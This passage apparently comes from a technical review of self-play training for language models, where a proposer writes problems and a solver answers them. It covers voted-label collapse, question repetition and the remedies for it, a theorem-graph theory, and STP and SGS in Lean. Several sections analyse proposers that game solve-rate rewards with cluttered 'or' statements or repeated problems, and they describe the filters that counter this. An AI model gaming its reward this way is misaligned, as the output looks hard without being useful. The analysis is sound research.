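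A single coat question would therefore do little harm. But if the solver makes the same mistake on every question about successive percentages, the challenger can earn 0.8 for each one, and the errors may add up. Wilson and colleagues expect voted labels to fail on such shared misconceptions. They did not test a system that writes its own questions, and their training runs were short, but correct labels still gave better final results than voted ones. On a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with correct ones.

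### Votes and home-made tests

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop with a narrower starting point, a topic such as algebra word problems. One model both proposes problems and solves them. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver makes four attempts and the majority answer becomes the label. The proposer earns one point unless all four answers agree or all four differ. Chen and colleagues considered taking the label from the proposer but saw no reason to trust it more than the solver, since both are the same model.

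Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. These figures average the best result from each of three runs, so they don't show whether accuracy later fell. Rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy on linear equations to 55.3%, about 70% of the full gain. The same reward raised multiplication accuracy to only 82.6%, so voting contributed much more there.

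One published example contains the kind of error that voting can reinforce. The proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, dropped the fraction and answered 235, but the correct value is about 235.69. If most of the solver's attempts had dropped the fraction, training would have rewarded 235, even though a calculator could have caught the mistake.

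For programming tasks, the proposer writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share that its program passes. Comparing the program's output with the expected output is exact, but the proposer can write the wrong expected output. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes four and earns a reward of 0.8. The proposer then receives its full reward, as it would for a difficult problem, because the solver has passed some tests but not all.

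### Separating admission from reward

Both systems use votes to select questions and to determine which answers to reward, so either use could cause a failure. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts a program's output.

A gate decided which tasks could enter training. When it was on, a program had to run and give the same output twice. When it was off, the system admitted any proposal it could parse. The solver's reward depended either on the program's real output (a grounded reward) or on agreement among 16 attempts, where an answer shared by k of them earned k/16. The proposer earned one minus the solve rate, calculated from either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

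The experiment also included a language of 15 operations that Pu and colleagues designed. An expression such as MAX(x, NEG(y)) returns the larger of x and −y, so x = 2 and y = −5 gives 5. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result, and the model could not have learned the notation in pretraining. The table gives the accuracy for the seven combinations they tested. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the 15-operation language.

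| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

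In Python, every system with the gate learned, and the rest collapsed. With the gate on, replacing real outputs with agreement lowered the solver's score by only four points. Better formatting, which a reward for agreement can also teach, may explain part of the rise from 0.14, as it may for Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics. But the small difference suggests that a definite answer mattered more in this setting than a guaranteed correct label.

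The collapses had different causes. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer in nearly every attempt. Within about 200 steps, the gap between their agreement and their accuracy was close to 1, the largest possible. Solvers rewarded for matching the programs' real outputs failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like how a set was ordered or how decimals were displayed, so no answer was reliably right.

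The small language cannot produce programs of that kind, and solvers trained on it with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy even without the gate. The abstract's claim that no reward is sufficient once the gate is off therefore holds for Python but not for the small language. The proposer's reward may also have made the Python result worse, because the formula, as Pu and colleagues write it, gives the maximum reward to a task that no attempt solves. Absolute Zero's formula, which the experiment did not test, would give an unanswerable program no reward.

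When the solver's reward came from agreement and the gate was off, grounding the proposer's reward in real outputs sped up the collapse in Python. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to agree without being right. In the small language, however, the solver paired with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18.

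### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested partly open gates with the agreement reward and the ungrounded proposer. When the gate admitted 5% of the programs it should reject, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate admitted 20% of these programs, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of problem was still slightly above its starting value at 40%, so it did not show this drop.

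These percentages are the share of invalid proposals that pass the gate, not the share of bad tasks in training. A 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted tasks invalid if half of all proposals are invalid, and 78% if nine in ten are. The threshold is also uncertain because the effect of a leak may depend on when it starts. In a separate run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a strict gate, although the same leak from the start had done almost no harm.

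A strict gate prevented collapse but did not keep the system learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. The fully grounded system learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly by reusing old tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks occasionally instead of loosening the gate.

### Learning from imperfect exercises

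People often learn from exercises they can check only imperfectly. Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison, to scholars who sharpen their thinking by questioning themselves in isolation. A student usually still learns from a textbook with a few wrong answers at the back. But the student can also decide that the book is wrong or ask somebody, whereas R-Zero's solver cannot dispute a label and receives no reward for a correct answer when the label is wrong.

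Experiments with fixed sets of problems give some idea of how much label error a solver can tolerate. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7B model with varying shares of the labels replaced by wrong answers from a model. The loss of accuracy grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. Some earlier studies had reported much greater tolerance, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in one widely used set were correct.

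How many wrong labels training can tolerate also depends on the model and the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that results worsened for Llama on mathematics and for Qwen on graph puzzles once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward stayed much the same at every error rate, which suggests that the model was memorizing the wrong answers. Monitoring that reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

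Voted labels carry an additional risk. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), training can reinforce a wrong label only if the model sometimes gives that answer itself. A random wrong label may never match any of the solver's attempts, but a voted label always comes from those attempts, so the solver can learn any wrong one.

The harm can also occur without a proposer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own votes improved on problems supplied by people, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated. A small set of problems with known correct answers was enough to show when to stop training. When problems are self-posed, the proposer may also learn to write more of the questions that the solver gets wrong.

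The evidence suggests that a model can learn from imperfect labels for a limited time, particularly when the errors are unrelated, but it does not establish a safe error rate for a system that writes its own problems. Exact checking removes wrong labels but does not ensure that the problems are worth solving. Bailey and colleagues saw their conjecturer drift in long runs even though Lean checked every proof.

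## Variety and repetition

A set of problems can have correct answers and the right difficulty but teach a solver little if they are all versions of one problem. Most of the proposer rewards described so far depend mainly on each problem separately, so a proposer can earn the most by repeating a problem that scores well.

### Why repetition pays

Suppose a proposer can write three kinds of problem, which earn average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 against the current solver. If it writes them in shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, its expected reward is

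0.9p₁ + 0.8p₂ + 0.7p₃

Writing equal shares of each kind gives an expected reward of 0.8, while writing only the first kind gives 0.9. The expected reward of a mixture is always a weighted average of the rewards for each kind, so no mixture can beat the best single kind. The benefit to the solver isn't a weighted average, because the solver usually learns less from the hundredth problem of one kind than from the first. A problem's value to the solver therefore depends on what else is in the set.

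The reward for a kind of problem falls as the solver masters it, which should push the proposer towards other kinds. In R-Zero, however, the solver stays fixed while the proposer, called the challenger, trains, so the reward doesn't fall in this way during that training. The challenger can also make the same kind of problem harder by changing the numbers, or return to an earlier kind in a later round.

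R-Zero tries to prevent repetition by grouping similar questions in a batch and subtracting from each question's reward the share of the batch in its group. Suppose questions of kind A earn 1.0 and questions of kind B earn 0.8 before the penalty. If 60% of the batch is A and 40% is B, both earn 0.4 after it, and the challenger gains nothing by changing the mixture. But this works only if all the A questions are put in one group. If they are split into 22 equal groups, each question in a batch made entirely of A loses only 1/22 and earns about 0.95. That is more than a B question can earn, so the challenger gains nothing by writing any.

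In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Zero's grouping to 200 questions from its fifth round. The grouping split the most common type of question into 22 groups.

### Wording, topic and ideas

The grouping fails because it compares wording, and questions can differ in wording, and even in topic, without needing different ideas. Consider three problems:

- A farm has 35 chickens and rabbits, with 94 legs in total. How many are rabbits?
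- A car park holds 20 motorcycles and cars, with 56 wheels in total. How many are cars?
- A theatre sold 50 tickets for $310, some at $5 and the rest at $8. How many cost $8?

One method solves all three problems. If all 35 animals were chickens, they would have 70 legs. The other 24 legs must come from rabbits, which have two more legs each, so there are 12 rabbits. In the same way, the 56 − 40 = 16 extra wheels mean there are 8 cars, and the 310 − 250 = 60 extra dollars mean that 20 of the $8 tickets were sold. A solver that has learned the method from the farm problem will gain little from the theatre problem.

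Problems that look alike can also need different methods. "Find the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7" and "Find the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 100 is divided by 7" have similar wording and the same topic. The first can be solved using the fact that the remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat as 2, 4, 1, which gives 2. The second can be solved by pairing the numbers, which gives a sum of 5,050 and a remainder of 3.

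R-Zero measures wording with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share. Researchers usually compare topics with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Comparing ideas requires some account of how to solve each problem. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate every question into a short Python function, with neutral variable names and the question's numbers as inputs. It then compares embeddings of the functions. All three word problems above would become nearly the same function, which solves two equations in two unknowns.

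Problems that share a method can differ in value. Li, He and colleagues' examples of repetition include two questions that ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, respectively. With 3, 4 and 5, the answer is 3, which is easy to spot because the divisors are consecutive. With 3, 5 and 7, the answer is 54, which takes some work to find. A rule that rejected every problem with a repeated method could remove the harder question along with the easy one.

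### How narrow the questions become

Several teams have measured repetition in R-Zero, and all found that its questions became less varied. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort samples of 200 questions into groups by mathematical setup and task. The five largest groups contained 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, grouped questions into 128 clusters by their embeddings. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters and R-Zero's into 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, almost two fifths of the total. Most of these asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Mishra prints five questions of this type, and one of them, which asks when xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1, has no answer. Divisibility would require xⁿ = −1 at every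 root of x² + x + 1, but those roots satisfy x³ = 1, so xⁿ is never −1.

To look for repetition between rounds, Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. It judged 71% of the new questions to be repeats at first and 84% by the end. The rise is more informative than the percentages themselves, because the researchers told GPT-4o to favour "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two questions as duplicates if, for example, both used modular arithmetic.

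The narrowing can start very early. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found that most of it happened between the first and second rounds. Overlap in wording stayed flat throughout, so a researcher tracking only that measure would have missed the change.

### Four remedies

R-Diverse instead compares questions by embeddings of their solution functions, and it keeps these embeddings from all earlier rounds. It penalizes a new question for being close to any one of them or to their average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training questions, so that the solver doesn't forget what it learned from them.

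Mishra's system, Prism, pays a bonus for questions in neglected clusters. It multiplies a question's reward for difficulty by

1 + 5e^(−n/m)

where n is the number of recent questions in its cluster and m is the average over all clusters. An empty cluster therefore pays six times the basic reward, a cluster with an average number of questions pays about 2.8 times, and one with five times the average pays hardly any bonus. The counts carry over from round to round and fade slowly. Mishra built the clusters from about 12,500 human-written problems, so people's choice of topics influences what counts as neglected.

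*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty from diversity, because a batch of problems can be varied even if the solver has already practised all of them. The method trains a detector on the solver's internal activity for past problems and penalizes the questioner for writing new ones that are too similar.

Vocabulary dropout, the method of Dineen and colleagues, restricts the proposer's vocabulary instead of comparing questions. For each batch, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens, apart from those needed for the required format. If a stock opening takes ten tokens and 25% of the vocabulary is blocked, the opening remains possible in only about 6% of batches. The proposer has to find other ways to write, and the blocked tokens change before it can learn to rely on a replacement.

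The table shows results on outside mathematics problems, averaged over seven benchmarks (six for vocabulary dropout). The Prism averages are calculated from its separate scores. Li, Huang and colleagues, whose team includes two of R-Zero's authors, did the reruns.

| Remedy | Starting model | R-Zero | With the remedy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 52.6 | +3.5 |
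| R-Diverse | Qwen3-8B | 54.7 | 56.5 | +1.8 |
| R-Diverse, rerun | Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 49.8 | +0.7 |
| Prism | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 52.5 | +2.6 |
| OCNR, rerun | Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 49.6 | +0.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% | Qwen3-4B | 38.3 | 39.3 | +1.0 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% | Qwen3-4B | 38.3 | 36.5 | −1.8 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% | Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 41.1 | +1.7 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% | Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 43.8 | +4.4 |

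### Did variety cause the gains?

All four remedies reduced repetition by their own measures, and most of the score differences are positive. But the benefit looks smaller in the reruns than in the original reports. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared the best of five rounds for each method, R-Diverse's advantage on the 4B model shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7. On a second model, OctoThinker-3B, R-Diverse scored 0.4 points above R-Zero and OCNR scored 0.1 below it. The team was testing its own rival method, so its reruns are not neutral either.

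Part of R-Diverse's original advantage comes from training for longer. It led by 1.6 points after three rounds, the length of the R-Zero run it was compared with. The extra rounds matter, because R-Diverse was still improving in the fifth, when R-Zero had fallen back to 42.9. Removing the memory of earlier questions lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of solutions lowered it by 2.1. Removing only the old questions from the solver's training lowered it by 1.4, so some of the benefit came from reviewing old questions rather than from new variety.

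Mishra tested Prism's diversity bonus by itself on only one benchmark, which has 500 problems. The bonus added 0.86 points, or about four problems, while the sampling error of a single score on this benchmark is about 1.8 points. The full method scored higher than R-Zero there with a bonus weight of 3 or 5, but lower with a weight of 1 or 8. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a reimplementation under identical conditions. But five of the seven match the scores in R-Diverse's table to two decimal places, which would be unlikely for separate runs, so the conditions may not have been identical.

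Dineen and colleagues averaged three runs and reported the final round instead of the best one, so their results are less likely to be due to luck or selection. The 8B solver improved by 4.4 points with 25% of the vocabulary blocked. It did better than the R-Zero baseline on three of four tests outside mathematics and worse on the fourth.

However, dropout also kept the 8B proposer's questions from becoming too easy. In the last round, 1,408 questions had a suitable difficulty with dropout, compared with 510 without it. Another language model judged 325 and 163 of these, respectively, to have correct answers. At 4B, the number of correct questions was almost the same, 269 with dropout and 275 without it. The Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of different question types, was still 11.4 higher with dropout among the well-posed questions, but the 4B solver scored 1.8 points lower.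 More variety didn't help at 4B, and the large gain came at 8B, where dropout also doubled the number of correct questions.

Another test suggests that the content of the questions plays some role. Dineen and colleagues took the questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4B solver on each set. The solver trained on dropout questions scored 41.3, and the one trained on baseline questions scored 38.2. The sets may have differed in size as well as variety, so the test doesn't establish that variety caused the higher score.

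Li, Huang and colleagues separated the effects of variety and validity more directly. Their system, R-Quest, checks whether a question is valid and whether it repeats the mathematical task of any of eight others chosen at random from the batch. If a fraction p of the batch shares its task, a question has a probability of about (1 − p)⁸ of passing the repetition check, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and 6% for p = 0.3. R-Zero scored 49.1, which rose to 50.3 with only the repetition check added, 51.0 with only the validity check, and 51.6 with both.

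Over ten rounds, it became clearer that checking for validity mattered more than checking for repetition. R-Zero fell to 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2. The version that checked only for repetition also collapsed late in training, while the one that checked only for validity declined more slowly and stayed above the untrained model. The validity check had outside help, because the solver first learned to recognize faulty questions from labels written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

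More variety also stopped helping beyond some point. When R-Quest compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the five largest groups in the fourth round made up 17% of the questions rather than 30%, but scores were lower throughout. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar problems, like the question whose answer is 54.

### A graph of theorems

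These experiments measure how different the questions are from each other. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, by Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li, starts instead from what the prover can do. It treats theorems as points in a graph and counts a theorem as known if the prover's success rate on it is at least a threshold p. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover in a given class, such as all the provers one neural network could become, has success rates on them within p/2 of each other. The class may include a prover trained only on geometry and another trained only on arithmetic, so two theorems that need unrelated ideas will usually fail this condition.

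A prover can progress by moving from one theorem to its neighbours. With p = 0.5, a prover that knows a theorem has at least a 25% chance of proving a given neighbour in one attempt, and at least about a 90% chance in eight. It can then train on the new proof until it knows that theorem too, and move on to that theorem's neighbours.

The simplest conjecturer in this framework takes a random walk. It starts from a theorem with a known proof and proposes one of its neighbours at random. Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on how well connected the graph is. Chen and Li assume that there is a constant κ such that, for every finite set A of theorems,

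(total number of neighbours of the theorems in A, counted separately for each theorem) ≤ κ × (number of edges leaving A)

In an infinite tree where every theorem has three neighbours, n connected theorems have a total of 3n neighbours and n + 2 edges leading out, so κ = 3 is enough. In an infinite line, n consecutive theorems have a total of 2n neighbours but only two edges leading out, so no constant κ works for every n. A walk along the line reaches at most two new theorems per round, while the number within reach on the tree roughly doubles at each step.

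Under this assumption, Chen and Li prove that the number of known theorems after t rounds is, with high probability, at least

C × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

Here C depends on the starting theorems, and ε is the share of the training distribution that the prover may fail to learn in each round. The growth is exponential if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). With κ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round.

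### Six theorems in one cluster or two

A large number of known theorems can still be a narrow collection. Chen and Li mention increasingly complex arithmetic problems as an example. Suppose there are two clusters of ten theorems, A1 to A10 and B1 to B10. Within each cluster, every theorem is a neighbour of every other, and the only edge between the clusters joins A10 to B10. Two provers know six theorems each:

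| Known theorems | Within one step | Within two steps | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A6 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| A1–A3 and B1–B3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The two provers know equally many theorems, but the second has twice as many within one step of those it knows. Chen and Li measure a prover's diversity by the number of theorems within τ steps. They interpret these as the theorems the prover could handle by reducing them to known ones in τ steps of reasoning. This interpretation is informal, since an edge means only that two theorems are about equally hard for each prover, not that a proof of one leads to a proof of the other. The comparison also depends on τ. The provers in the example tie at τ = 0, where the measure counts only known theorems, and at τ = 3, where both reach every theorem.

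A conjecturer controls the training problems and not the prover's knowledge directly, so Chen and Li define a related measure for a training distribution. Draw a theorem from the distribution and take τ random steps. If q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long random walk spends there, the diversity of the distribution is

1 / Σ [q(x)² / π(x)]

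The maximum is 1, when q and π are the same. In the example with τ = 1, if we ignore the single edge between the clusters, training equally on A1–A6 gives about 0.50, while training equally on the six theorems spread over both clusters gives about 0.97.

Chen and Li's improved conjecturer uses this measure to choose among neighbours. At A10, an ordinary random walk picks each of the ten neighbours with equal probability, so it moves to B10, the only one in the B cluster, 10% of the time. The other nine lead to almost the same places, so giving weight to all of them adds little diversity. Maximizing the measure raises the probability of B10 to about 50%.

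Chen and Li prove a benefit for a family of graphs made of equal, fully connected clusters. If each cluster contains M theorems and connects to r others, their bound on the number of steps needed to spread over the graph falls by a factor proportional to M/r², so the advantage is large only when the clusters are big and have few connections. In a graph that meets the earlier connectivity assumption, any finite set of theorems already has many others nearby, so increasing the number of known theorems also increases diversity. The new measure therefore matters most where the guarantee of exponential growth does not apply.

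### What real provers may not satisfy

The growth theorem requires an infinite graph that is well connected everywhere, and nobody knows whether the theorems within reach of a real prover form such a graph. Chen and Li's worked example is a ring of problems about discrete logarithms, in which each problem has two neighbours. It satisfies their condition on neighbours if adjacent problems are about equally hard for every prover, but the growth theorem doesn't cover it because it is finite.

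The conjecturer must also be able to list a theorem's neighbours, but theorems with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, it is easy to prove that 29 is a sum of three integer cubes, because 3³ + 1³ + 1³ = 29. The same statement about 33 was open until 2019, when a computer search found a solution with 16-digit numbers, some of them negative. A language model that changed 29 to 33 would appear to have written a close variant, but the new problem would be far harder than any the prover could be expected to solve.

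Chen and Li also assume that the prover reaches the required success rate on nearly all of each new distribution in every round, but a real network may forget earlier theorems as it learns new ones. They further assume that the random walk is reversible, meaning that over a long run it goes from x to y as often as from y to x. A trained conjecturer that tends to make statements harder or longer would probably violate this condition. Their results are mathematical and don't show how much their conjecturer would help a language model prove theorems in Lean.

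## Artificial difficulty

A proposer can make a problem harder by making its solution depend on an idea the solver has to find. It can also add clutter, such as extra clauses, assumptions or symbols, which makes a proof harder to find without making the theorem more informative. If the solver succeeds equally often on both kinds of problem, a reward based on solve rate is the same for both.

### Clutter and depth

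A proposer can make an easy statement harder by joining it with "or" to seven others that can't be proved. An "or" statement is true if at least one clause is true, so the solver has to pick the right clause and prove it. If the solver can always prove that clause on its own, but can't tell it from the other seven and picks one at random, it succeeds one time in eight. Under Absolute Zero's 1 − s formula, one success in eight attempts gives the proposer the highest possible reward, 7/8, while the provable clause alone would give it none.

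This example is hypothetical. Eight random attempts won't always include exactly one success. All eight fail 34% of the time, which lowers the average reward to about 0.53. Using four clauses would raise the average to about 0.65.

If A is true, then "A or B" is also true, so adding a clause with "or" never makes a theorem stronger. The eight-clause statement is harder for this solver than its one provable clause, yet it is weaker. This suggests a test for clutter. If deleting part of a statement leaves one that is at least as strong and that the solver proves easily, the difficulty came from the deleted part. The four extra identities in MINIMO's group theorem are clutter by this test. The statement 0 + n = n has nothing to delete, and a solver that doesn't try induction will fail to prove it.

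A theorem can contain the word "or" without being cluttered. If a prime number p divides ab, then p divides a or p divides b. Deleting either clause makes this theorem false. For example, 3 divides 2 × 6 but not 2. The test also misses difficulty that comes from length alone. In the chain of 135 sums described earlier, every instruction affects the answer, so none can be deleted, but no step needs a new idea.

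### STP's filters

In STP, Dong and Ma tried to keep the conjecturer from writing "artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals". They used one pretrained model as both conjecturer and prover. Before self-play, they trained it to write conjectures using pairs of theorems from libraries of human proofs. The theorems in each pair came from the same file, and their proofs used the same lemma. Dong and Ma gave the model the lemma and the earlier theorem with its proof, and trained it to write the later theorem.

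During self-play, the starting theorem, or seed, is a LeanWorkbook statement that the model has already proved. One seed was 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The model used it to produce (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but has a similar proof. Some lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, occur in many proofs, so Dong and Ma let each lemma appear in at most a tenth of the inputs.

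The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. A conjecture can enter the conjecturer's training data only if it meets three conditions:

- Between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeed.
- A successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer was given.
- The conjecture is not among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements.

The last condition, which Dong and Ma call an elegancy filter, works against statements like the eight-clause "or". Suppose the provable clause has 40 characters and its proof has 60, a proof-to-statement length ratio of 1.5. If all eight clauses are the same length, the full statement has over 320 characters, but its proof needs only a few characters beyond those 60 to select the provable clause, so the ratio falls to about 0.2.

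The filter always removes the same share of candidates, however many are cluttered. If 80% were cluttered, it could remove at most a quarter of the cluttered ones, so at least 75% of the remaining conjectures would still be cluttered. It also has little effect on clutter that lengthens both the statement and the proof, as MINIMO's extra identities do.

Joining unrelated statements with "and" lengthens both as well. Dong and Ma print one such conjecture to show the format of the conjecturer's output. For positive numbers with a + b + c = 1, it states that

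a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4

All three denominators in the second part equal 1, so that part says only that 3 ≥ 3/4.

The conjectures that pass the filter then receive different weights in training. In early experiments, most conjectures had become exercises in algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. Dong and Ma therefore match each unproved LeanWorkbook statement to the most similar conjecture, according to the model's own embeddings. A conjecture's weight depends on how many statements match it and is capped at about three times the average. For example, if 40 of 100 unproved statements concern number theory but only one of ten conjectures does, the cap reduces that conjecture's maximum share of the total weight from 40% to about 30%. Conjectures that match no statement get no weight, so the unproved statements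 influence what the conjecturer learns to write.

### What STP achieved

After 48 rounds in Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, more than double the 13.2% proved by the best earlier system. Many of the remaining statements are probably false. Dong and Ma checked 20 of them by hand and found only seven provable, so they estimate that between 39% and 69% of the whole collection is provable. The final model also proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, with 3,200 attempts per problem. The comparable DeepSeek prover, trained by reinforcement learning, proved 54.9%.

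The conjectures contributed to this result. With 128 attempts per problem, the final model proved 61.2% of miniF2F, but only 58.3% when Dong and Ma left proofs of conjectures out of its last round of training. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the elegancy filter from the effects of the weighting and the choice of seeds.

The contrast described earlier, between 131 correct proofs in 2.5 million attempts and at least 47% of conjectures proved, comes from a separate Isabelle run with the most powerful automatic tactics switched off. The first figure counts attempts and the second counts conjectures, which need only one success each, so the gap is smaller than it looks, though still very large.

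Dong and Ma describe one of their published conjectures as "somewhat unusual". The conjecture is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The seed theorem already establishes that the remainder is always zero, so the conjecture is weaker than its seed, and Dong and Ma doubt that it would appear in any dataset. But it is short, and proving it still requires the solver to connect remainders with divisibility, so even an odd statement like this can be useful practice.

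### A model that judges the conjectures

Bailey and colleagues replaced these filters with a language model called the Guide. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), works on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. To build the set, they removed problems that existing provers solved easily and any whose negation a prover could prove. GPT-5 mini then flagged others that looked impossible. The solver, conjecturer and Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that already writes Lean proofs.

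In every round, the solver makes eight attempts at each of the 3,323 target problems. For each target still unsolved, the conjecturer writes one lemma or related theorem, which should be simpler than the target and useful for proving it. The solver also makes eight attempts at each conjecture.

The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 − s, but it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the conjecture is among the 30% with the highest solve rates in the batch. The second comes from the Guide, which rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. Its score is

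relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero. The rubric uses those levels for conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses or deeply nested logic.

The table applies these rules to three invented conjectures.

| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Guide score | Solve rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short, useful lemma | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4/8 | 3.5 |
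| The same lemma hidden among eight clauses | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A short, unrelated theorem | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1/8 | 3.5 |

The Guide removes all reward for the cluttered version but penalizes irrelevance much less. An unrelated theorem that is hard enough earns as much as a useful lemma of medium difficulty. Keeping the conjecturer on topic therefore depends partly on its instructions.

Fitted curves predict that, with unlimited training, SGS would solve 7% more targets than the best ordinary reinforcement learning method, which trained on the targets alone. SGS also overtook STP on the same problems after about one million generated proofs. After 6.3 million, it had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of its starting model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors SGS, which had by then made well over a thousand attempts at each target.

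Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of these, but it had 8 million generations.

### Without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. All the versions in the table train the solver with the same method.

| Version | Conjecturer sees targets | Conjecturer's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
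| Full SGS | Yes | Solve rate and Guide | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Solve rate | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | None | Worse than no Guide, better than ordinary training |
| No targets and no Guide | No | Solve rate | No better than ordinary training |

Without the Guide, the share of the conjecturer's statements with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80% late in the run, compared with less than 10% among the target problems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length in the target set. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to their values in the target set.

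One target theorem, about the sides of a triangle, required separate cases. By round 195, the conjecturer in full SGS had written a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural way to handle one case. The version without the Guide had turned the same target into a convoluted series of "or" clauses.

The cluttered conjectures were not too hard for the solver. The version without the Guide produced far more conjectures suitable for training, but the extra practice didn't help the solver with the targets. A researcher who looked only at the amount of usable training data would have preferred this version.

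The Guide had a much smaller effect on the number of targets solved. The difference between 67.1% and 65.5% is about 53 problems. When Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve to random halves of the data from the full system, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about smaller differences. If the other ceiling is equally uncertain, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Leaving out the last 30% of the training data also lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. These checks cover only uncertainty in the fitted curve, and a second training run could vary by more.

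The measured results give somewhat better support, because the full system was ahead of the version without the Guide throughout training. But the tangled conclusions became common only after about 4 million generations, so the earlier part of the lead must have another cause. Perhaps the Guide favoured more relevant conjectures.

Removing both the targets and the Guide had a larger effect than removing the Guide alone. With both removed, the conjecturer received a fixed request for a theorem from any area of mathematics. It wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, yet the solver did no better than with ordinary training. No version kept a Guide that judged clarity while hiding the targets, so the experiment doesn't show whether problems that were clear but unrelated to the targets would have helped.

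### A rubric written after the fact

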